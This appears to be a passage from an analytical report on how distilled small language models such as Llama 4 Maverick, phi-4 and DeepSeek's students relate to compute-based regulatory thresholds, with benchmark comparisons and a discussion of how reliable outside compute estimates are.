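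Qwen3-30B-A3B came within about three points of Qwen3-32B on all four tests with less than a tenth of its pretraining compute. Distillation is only part of the reason. The smaller model's base version was already about level with the base version of Qwen3-14B, which took almost five times as much compute, so the mixture-of-experts design had made it efficient before post-training began. Among the dense students, though, those trained with more compute scored higher on all four tests, and the smallest gained little from such strong teachers.

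None of the eight models reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Qwen3-14B and both of its possible teachers would total less than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Qwen3-14B with only one teacher falls just under the threshold.

Alibaba kept the approach for its next models, which also process images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that distilling strong models into weak ones greatly reduced the compute needed to build the small versions. The 2026 report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, which combines reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation in several domains, names distillation in its title. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites that report.

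## Teachers above a threshold with students below it

DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 teachers each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so they would have fallen below the EU's systemic-risk threshold along with their students. A student matters more for the argument about thresholds when its teacher was above the threshold. Google's Gemma 3 models may be such students, but Google did not name their teacher in its report. The better candidates are Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Microsoft's phi-4 and some small commercial models.

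### Llama 4 and its unreleased teacher

Meta released two mixture-of-experts models in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. Each has 17 billion active parameters, out of a total of 400 billion in Maverick and 109 billion in Scout. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also previewed Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta said distillation from Behemoth improved both released models, but it described the method only for Maverick.

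Meta calls the method codistillation because Behemoth was still in training. At each position, Maverick learned from both the actual next token and Behemoth's probabilities for it, and Meta changed the balance between the two during training.

Meta's published details for the students appear in Microsoft's model catalog, under Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion. For Behemoth, the calculation below uses the 30 trillion tokens that Meta gave as the minimum size of its overall data mixture:

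Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Scout: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Behemoth: 6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute figures for the two students are reliable. Meta also reported 2.38 million H100 GPU-hours for Maverick and 5 million for Scout. Even at half the chips' peak speed, those hours would come to only 4.2 × 10^24 and 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

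Behemoth's figure is less certain because Meta never said how many tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training compute, gives the same 5.2 × 10^25 as a preliminary estimate. But Behemoth needed only 5.8 trillion tokens to pass 10^25 FLOP. Meta said it was training the model on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each, and at that rate training would have passed the threshold in a little over nine days.

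Behemoth, the teacher, was probably at about five times the EU's compute threshold, while Maverick was at 22% of it. Including the teacher's compute brings Maverick's total to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 24 times the compute used to train Maverick alone. Behemoth would have been below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even New York's original clause on distilled models would not have covered Maverick, because it applied only to students of models above 10^26 FLOP.

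Codistillation also affects how much compute a regulator would count. Running a finished Behemoth over Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times as much as training Maverick and enough to cross the European threshold on its own. Meta avoided most of this by reusing the probabilities that Behemoth produced during its own training. It ran separate passes only for new data, which made up less than half of what Maverick trained on. That limits the extra compute to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Maverick's total to 8.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If the Commission treated a teacher's probabilities as a kind of synthetic data, a company that distilled from a finished Behemoth could exceed the threshold while Meta stayed below it with much the same student.

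Meta compared its new models with Llama 3.1 405B, its largest earlier release. Epoch AI estimates the 405B model's training compute from its published size and token count.

| Model, after instruction tuning | Training FLOP | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 80.5 | 69.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | 74.3 | 57.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.4 | 49.0 | 27.7 |

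In this table, the ranking by compute is the reverse of the ranking by score. Maverick outscored a model above the threshold with a seventeenth of its compute. It is hard to say how much of that result came from Behemoth. Meta used Behemoth as a teacher during pretraining, yet the base versions of Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B scored nearly the same, at 85.5% and 85.2% on MMLU and 62.9% and 61.6% on MMLU-Pro. Most of Maverick's lead appeared only after post-training, which Meta had redesigned around reinforcement learning. Meta also described Maverick as comparable in reasoning and coding to an updated DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek pretrained V3 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and without deliberately using a teacher, so a developer could reach about the same performance with 1.5 times Maverick's compute.

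Behemoth's own abilities are uncertain too. Meta said it outscored GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, but outsiders never had the chance to check. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned the model before release because it performed poorly.

### The dispute over Maverick's results

In its announcement, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the model that people could download. LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to win human votes. The Decoder (2025) noted that the experimental model's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of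 emoticons.

LMArena then rated the public version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, according to AINews. Epoch AI estimates that those three took between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so in LMArena's ratings the models above the threshold did better than the one below it.

Doubts about the Llama 4 results extend beyond LMArena. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's report on the interview adds that the team used different models for different benchmarks. It is unclear which scores this affects, so the table above is best read as Meta's most flattering account of its models.

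Llama 4 is the best-documented case of its kind, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta no credit for disclosing sources of synthetic data. It also gives none for disclosing training compute, because Meta published chip time without a FLOP figure. The chip time covers only Scout and Maverick, and Meta published no total for the teacher.

### Phi-4, a student that beat its teacher on two tests

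Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text generated by a teacher model, as DeepSeek's students did, but from the start of pretraining. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) names OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, followed by 250 billion more to prepare it for longer texts. That works out to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, or 9% of the European threshold.

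Synthetic text accounts for 40% of phi-4's pretraining tokens, and web pages rewritten by a model for another 15%. Microsoft had only about 580 billion distinct tokens of the two combined and trained on them repeatedly, going through the synthetic text almost 14 times. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took roughly a quarter as much compute as pretraining, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. On that estimate, the total that counts toward the EU's threshold rises to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

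The estimates of the teacher's compute come from outside OpenAI. Epoch AI's best estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its separate analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes a 10% chance that the true figure is below 1 × 10^25 and a 10% chance that it is above 5 × 10^25. There is therefore about a 10% chance that GPT-4o was also below the threshold.

Microsoft's scores include GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's smaller version:

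| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 56.1 | 50.6 | 40.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 84.8 | 88.1 | 81.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.6 | 90.6 | 86.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 | 9.9 |

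Phi-4 beat its teacher on the first two tests and trailed it on the other 11 that Microsoft reported. The mathematics result does not seem to come from having seen the problems before, because phi-4 also outscored much larger models on American school contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft had collected all its training data. The SimpleQA score looks worse than it should, because Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. But the model does know fewer facts, and it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up person with a plausible name.

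### How a student can exceed its teacher

As with DeepSeek's traces, selecting among a teacher's answers can make the training data more accurate than the teacher. Microsoft often sampled several answers to a question and kept the most common one. Suppose GPT-4o gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. A single answer is wrong 40% of the time, but the most common of 15 answers is wrong only 21% of the time. If the mistakes vary, voting works even better. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the teacher usually gets wrong. If GPT-4o is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the most common answer is right only 21% of the time. Microsoft threw out questions on which all the answers differed, as well as questions that were too easy to be useful because all the answers agreed.

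Other steps brought in information that the teacher did not have to supply. Microsoft ran generated code against tests and discarded what failed. For some programming examples, it started with existing code and had a model write the matching request, so the student learned to produce the original code. It also collected tens of millions of problems from websites and other outside sources, and found them much more useful than questions written by a model. It also had a model criticize and revise its own first answers, which can help if spotting an error is easier than avoiding it.

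The rest of Microsoft's explanation concerns post-training, which used direct preference optimization. This method gives the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and trains it to favor the better one. Abdin and colleagues observed that whether a solution is correct often depends on a few tokens. They found these tokens by sampling many continuations from different points in a solution and checking where the share of correct final answers changed sharply. Each training pair then contrasted one good token with one bad one. A second round compared whole responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4, with GPT-4o as the judge.

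| Stage of phi-4's post-training | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| After preferences between single tokens | 53.6 | 80.5 |
| After preferences between whole responses | 56.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 50.6 | 74.6 |

On MATH, phi-4 already scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, after fine-tuning, so the data alone may explain that result. On GPQA Diamond, it scored lower until Microsoft added the preference training. Abdin and colleagues conclude that their methods "go beyond distillation", which seems right for these two tests. GPT-4o was still important, since it was phi-4's teacher and also judged the last round of preference training.

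Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a useful comparison because it is the same size as phi-4. It was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and scored 42.9% on GPQA Diamond and 75.6% on MATH. Phi-4 did better on both with a little over half the compute. Microsoft's own experiments suggest that relying on synthetic text weakens general knowledge. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text scored 12 points higher than phi-4's predecessor on HumanEval but 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

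### Small commercial models

Google has been the clearest about its methods. Its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) confirms that models of "Flash size and below" use distillation, as the Gemini 1.5 series did. As with Gemma 3, the students learn from a reduced set of the teacher's probabilities. The description of the method doesn't name the teacher or give any compute figures. The obvious guess is that Gemini 2.5 Pro taught Gemini 2.5 Flash. Epoch AI lists Pro as above 10^25 FLOP, but this is speculation based on the model's ability and the chips Google had available. So we know that Gemini Flash is a student, but not whether it or its teacher is above the threshold.

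Published estimates for OpenAI's small models cover their training compute but don't establish whether they had a teacher. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that OpenAI's early reasoning models, including o3-mini, added between 1% and 30% to the compute of a base model, which it presumes was GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. If o3-mini was built on GPT-4o mini, its total would be between 1.0 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini is probably below the threshold because it is a small model. GPT-4o mini scored within two points of GPT-4o on MATH but ten points lower on GPQA Diamond. Distillation could explain these scores, but so could careful training on other data.

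Any small model is cheap and fast to run, however the developer trained it, so low prices and high speeds don't show that a model was distilled, although people often take them as signs of it. They do suggest few active parameters, though a company can also cut prices for commercial reasons. Few active parameters in turn suggest modest training compute, but only if the developer did not compensate by training on more tokens.

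A shared family name is no better as evidence that one model taught another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that followed the larger Claude 3 Opus. His statement does not cover Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line. Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make Grok-3 and Grok-3 mini a candidate pair for the American threshold, but only if the larger model taught the smaller one.

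Benchmark scores don't help much in identifying distilled models either. On Epoch AI's capability scale, which combines results from many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 140.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano 139.8 and an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 139.7. The uncertainty range on each score is six to eight points wide, so these small models are indistinguishable on this scale, although Google has confirmed using distillation for its model.

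The small models of late 2026 raise the same problem. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks and agentic work. A week later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. Google's earlier practice makes it plausible that both models were distilled, but a lower price is not evidence of distillation.

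A teacher may also remain unreleased for months, or permanently, as Behemoth did. In September, Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Google had released a series of small models while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unavailable. If those models had an unreleased teacher, outsiders could not compare it with them.

### How reliable are outside estimates?

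Most of the compute figures for commercial models come from Epoch AI, which explains its methods in *Estimation*. It prefers to calculate compute from a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), as in the formula C ≈ 6ND. If the developer hasn't published those, Epoch AI uses chip time, assuming where necessary that large training runs reach 30% to 50% of the chips' peak speed. When it has neither, it estimates compute from benchmark scores.

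For this last method, Epoch AI uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the unknown model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across the available benchmarks. The figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from this method.

Epoch AI tested how well a model's scores predict its training compute by hiding the true figures for several models and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For Qwen2.5-72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database as confident, likely or speculative, meaning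 they could be off by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in either direction. All three margins are far larger than the 30% error that the Commission allows providers.

Other people tend to leave out these margins when they reuse the numbers. Wani and colleagues converted 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o into 27,777,778 hours of chip time, more than 20 times what they calculated for Qwen3-8B. They gave no range for either number. With Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, the ratio could be from 6 to 29.

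Estimating training compute from benchmark scores assumes the usual relationship between the two, which may not hold for distilled models. On the GPQA curve alone, phi-4 would appear to have taken more compute than GPT-4o because it scored higher, but its real compute was probably tens of times lower. An outsider using this method could place a student above the threshold when it was really below, and conclude that the threshold had worked. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the relationship is already built into them.

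Llama 4 shows that a company can train a teacher well above 10^25 FLOP and release a student well below it, since that conclusion depends only on Meta's own figures and leaves a wide margin for error. It is weak evidence that the student came close to the teacher in ability, because nobody outside Meta could test the teacher. Phi-4 is better evidence on that point, because outsiders could use both models and the student's compute is known. However, it beat GPT-4o on only two of 13 tests, and its teacher's compute is only estimated to be above the threshold. For the small commercial models, Google has confirmed that it routinely uses distillation for its Flash models. But these models can't be used to measure how often a threshold misses a capable student until developers disclose the teacher and the compute for both models.

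## What near-frontier means and where students fall short

Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on two tests and trailed it on 11, so whether it matched GPT-4o depends on what counts as a match. Strong small models are commonly called "near-frontier", which is also ambiguous. The frontier consists of the most capable models available at a given time, and a student can be close to it in one respect and far behind in another.

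### Three kinds of match

The weakest claim is that a student and a larger model score the same on one test. A broader claim is that they score the same across many tests of different abilities. The strongest claim is that they are equally useful on new tasks that nobody designed as a test and neither developer could have prepared for.

Published results for students mostly support claims about one test or a few similar ones. DeepSeek ran R1 on 20 benchmarks, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for its six students on only five, all in mathematics, science and programming. Those five don't measure how well the students write, recall facts or repair software.

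A claim of near-frontier performance also needs a date. When DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in January 2025, the student beat GPT-4o by 63 points on AIME 2024. But that version of GPT-4o was eight months old and did not write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1, which was then at the frontier, did reason this way, and it scored 6.6 points higher than the student on AIME and 13.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond.

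DeepSeek published scores for OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, on a much wider range of tests, and they show how much the choice of test matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones, although public evidence does not settle whether o1-mini was. In the table, SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot test work on existing software, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and FRAMES of questions that require reasoning over long documents.

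| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 63.6 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 759 | 1820 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9 | 60.0 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | 87.2 | 85.2 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | 16.0 | 32.9 | 61.7 |
| FRAMES | 80.5 | 76.9 | – |
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 7.0 | 47.0 |

The Codeforces rating of o1-mini is close to o1's and far above GPT-4o's, but its SimpleQA score is far below theirs.

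Combining many tests into one number gives a fairer overall comparison but hides this unevenness. On Epoch AI's capability scale, o1-mini scores 136.6 and o1 scores 142.7, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on this scale since the first reasoning models appeared, so the difference is roughly five months of progress. A user who needs obscure facts would find o1-mini much further behind than that.

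### The imitation models of 2023

Early in 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by making their own imitation models. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

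The results looked impressive at first. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers judged around 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

However, training on the ChatGPT conversations did not improve scores on tests with definite answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on MMLU and on HumanEval, a programming test, did not improve either, and adding more conversations did not help.

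The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a machine-learning technique with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the imitation model's explanation was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly right. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern when Gudibande and colleagues used it as the judge.

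Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly draws out knowledge already in the base model. Larger base models did improve the scores, so they advised open-source developers to work on better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

### What later students changed

Training on a stronger model's answers can greatly improve problem solving, so this conclusion is false in its broad form. DeepSeek's student model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored more than 40 points higher on AIME 2024 than its base model. A program marks each AIME answer right or wrong, so a confident style can't raise the score.

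DeepSeek's method differed from the 2023 experiments in several ways that could explain the better result. The traces contained the teacher's full working, and DeepSeek had checked the final answers. One pass through its dataset covered about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. The base models were also much stronger. DeepSeek thus had both the very large imitation dataset and the more capable base model that Gudibande and colleagues had named as the two ways to close the gap.

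Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow imitation worked. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained the 13-billion-parameter model on them. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. DeepSeek's training of its students resembles this experiment on a far larger scale, since three-quarters of the training samples were reasoning problems and all five published tests measure reasoning.

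The reasoning students did not disprove other parts of the 2023 argument. The performance of each of DeepSeek's students still depended on its base model. Human ratings can still mislead, as when Meta tuned a version of Maverick to win votes. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. The success of the reasoning students also gives no reason to think that training a small model on a few billion tokens of worked solutions would give it broad factual knowledge.

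### Factual recall

The lowest scores for small models are often on factual recall, as with o1-mini's 7.0% and phi-4's 3.0% on SimpleQA.

A small model may not have room to store enough facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained, and measured how much of it the models could reproduce.

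A birth date within a 200-year period is one of about 73,000 possible dates, so specifying it takes 16 bits. At two bits per parameter, storing it would take eight parameters, not counting whose birthday it is. A 1.5-billion-parameter model could hold about 3 billion bits, a 32-billion-parameter model 64 billion, and a 671-billion-parameter model like R1 about 1.3 trillion. The two-bit figure applies when training repeats each fact many times. Most obscure facts appear rarely on the web, so real models probably store less.

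Reasoning may need fewer parameters than factual knowledge because one method solves many problems. A model that has learned to factor quadratics can factor new ones, but it has to learn each person's birthday separately. It can also keep intermediate results in its written working instead of its parameters. If this is right, a student can lose most of its teacher's facts and keep much of its skill in mathematics, which fits VibeThinker-3B's strong AIME scores and weaker GPQA Diamond score.

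However, there is a limit to how far reasoning can be compressed. DeepSeek's smallest student did far worse on AIME than the larger ones. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

Capacity doesn't fully explain SimpleQA scores either. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 20.1%. DeepSeek then trained it into R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and R1-Zero scored 30.3%. The two models have the same number of parameters, and the reasoning problems probably taught R1-Zero few new facts. It probably got better at retrieving facts the base model had already stored, or at answering in the form the test requires.

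The weakness also matters less when the model is given the facts. On FRAMES, o1-mini scored less than four points below GPT-4o, compared with 31 points below on SimpleQA. A small model connected to a search engine could therefore be much more useful than its recall suggests, if it can use the search engine well.

If Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate also holds roughly for mixture-of-experts models, factual capacity depends on total parameters, while training compute depends on active ones. Two models with the same training compute could then differ greatly in how many facts they store.

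### Noise in small tests

AIME has 30 problems a year, which is too few to separate models with similar scores. If a model has probability p of solving each problem, and it attempts n problems once each, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with p = 0.726 and n = 30, this gives a standard error of 8.1 percentage points. The range within two standard errors of p is about 56% to 89%.

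DeepSeek reduced the noise by having each model attempt every AIME problem 64 times and averaging the results. This cuts the standard error on those 30 problems to at most 1 point. It does not remove the luck in which problems the contest included, so the standard error in estimating how the model would do on other problems of the same kind could still be as high as 8 points.

The 63-point lead over GPT-4o is more than six standard errors, so it can't be due to chance. The 6.6-point gap to o1 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 11 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because models tend to fail the same problems. It would take about 330 problems, or 11 years of contests, for a 6.6-point gap to equal two standard errors, so we can't tell from AIME alone whether the student was behind o1 or level with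 it. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the 13.6-point gap is about three standard errors. This is good evidence that o1 was better.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) examines how reasoning scores shift with the evaluation settings and with the random seed, which determines the tokens a model happens to pick. DeepSeek found that making a reasoning model always choose its most probable token led to more repetition and to scores that varied widely between versions of the model, so it used random sampling instead.

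Separate tests of the same DeepSeek student can give very different scores. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME in DeepSeek's own tests and 83.3% in the comparison with s1K, a gap that chance could easily explain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 14-billion-parameter student's results on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek reported 59.1%, but Epoch AI's data, which come mostly from the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis, list 48%. That is about three standard errors lower, so the test settings probably differed. The two sources give almost the same score for the 32-billion-parameter student.

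### Contamination and unfamiliar problems

A model can also score well because of contamination, which means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in its training data. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by deleting any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the pretraining data. The contest problems it used in post-training all dated from before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledges that such a filter misses paraphrased questions, so tests published before 2024 may still be contaminated. DeepSeek also could not filter the pretraining data of the students' base models, Qwen and Llama, because other companies had already pretrained them.

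New contests are a better check for contamination. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 75% on AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had trained it, while o1 went from 79.2% to 80%. With 30 problems a year, changes of this size are within the noise. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also kept most of its gain on the 2025 and 2026 contests, so contamination can't account for much of that gain.

Even a new AIME problem, though, resembles thousands of others that a student can train on. Distilled models may be especially prone to doing well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. It estimates that distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The two reductions would be closer in size if the students had become better at everything.

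Private tests make this kind of tuning harder because developers have not seen the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones on public and private tests, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from faulty hosting rather than ability. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores. The comparison covers open models of every size, so the figure for small students could be higher or lower.

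### Long tasks

In an agentic task, a model works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a search engine or a command line and choosing each step based on earlier results. Small differences in reliability per step can become large differences in success over a long task. If errors are independent and any error is fatal, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, while a model at 98% would complete it only 13% of the time. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, but a small model may also be worse at recovering.

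Software benchmarks give some evidence of this. o1-mini was fairly close to o1 on Codeforces, where problems are short and self-contained, but scored barely half as high as o1 on Aider Polyglot, which involves editing code in several programming languages. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where o1-mini scored 41.6% and o1 scored 48.9%. These comparisons are imperfect because DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports. DeepSeek also ran SWE-bench Verified with a fixed procedure instead of letting the model choose its own steps, so even that test involves little independent work.

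DeepSeek's students had a further disadvantage because their teacher, R1, was weak in this area. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, so students could hardly learn to use them from its traces. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on AIME 2024, but on SWE-bench Verified it scored only 49.2%, compared with V3's 42.0%.

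Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it illustrates the difference between equal scores and equal usefulness. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. Developers improve on it until the scores no longer distinguish between models, and by then the leading companies have moved on to a new kind of ability. They say reasoning defined one era and agentic work defines the current one. A student that matches the frontier on AIME may therefore be matching it on a test from the previous era.

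The leading open models of 2026 are much better at agentic work. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. They also find that in each new era, open models have taken half as long to catch up as in the one before. The size of the remaining gap depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on its general capability scale. According to its research list *Open-weight models*, they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October and about seven months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

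These 2026 figures show that open models fall further behind on some specialised tasks than on a general index. They don't show how much of that comes from size, because none of them compares a small model with a large one. The older scores for o1-mini and o1 are more direct evidence about small models on software tasks, though both models are long out of date.

### The gap in months

Another way to measure near-frontier performance is by how long small models take to reach the scores of earlier frontier models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this lag at 6 to 12 months for open models that fit on one consumer graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of open-model research contains no newer estimate.

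The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI assumed that users compress each parameter to about half a byte and leave room for the text the model is working on. That limits models to about 28 billion parameters on the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. For each of four measures, Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the best small open models over time and another to the best models of any kind. It then calculated the average distance between the two lines.

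| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LMArena ratings | 12.4 |

The first three measures are not fully independent, because the index includes the other two tests. The lag is much longer in LMArena's ratings, which come from users' votes, but small models were gaining about 125 points a year there while the frontier gained 80.

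Several assumptions probably make the lag look too short. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. It also took scores from existing evaluations instead of running the compressed models on a consumer card, so the scores may not reflect any accuracy lost in compression. It allowed for only about 8,000 tokens of text, although some reasoning models write 20,000 per answer. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens would take up about 15 gibibytes of memory instead of 6.6. By the same arithmetic, the limit for an RTX 5090 would fall from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, which would exclude R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen3-32B.

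A lag of a few months can also be a large gap in ability when the frontier is moving fast. In July 2025, the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. That was one point below o1, a frontier model when it came out seven months earlier, but 13 points below Grok 4, which xAI had released less than a week before EXAONE.

More recently, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open model of any size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Models that fit on a consumer card are a subset of open models, so in late 2026 the best of them must be at least that far behind on the same measure. How much further is unknown without a new estimate.

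Because of the size limit, nearly all the models in Epoch AI's consumer category, including several students such as phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek's, are also likely to be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A dense model with 40 billion parameters would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. On the benchmarks Epoch AI used, models below the threshold were matching the previous year's frontier scores. Epoch AI names distillation as one of the causes, along with growth in open developers' training runs and better consumer chips.

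## How much of the gain comes from distillation

While small models were catching up, their developers also built better base models, trained them on far more text, found more efficient designs and taught models to write longer answers. A student's high score therefore doesn't show how much its teacher contributed.

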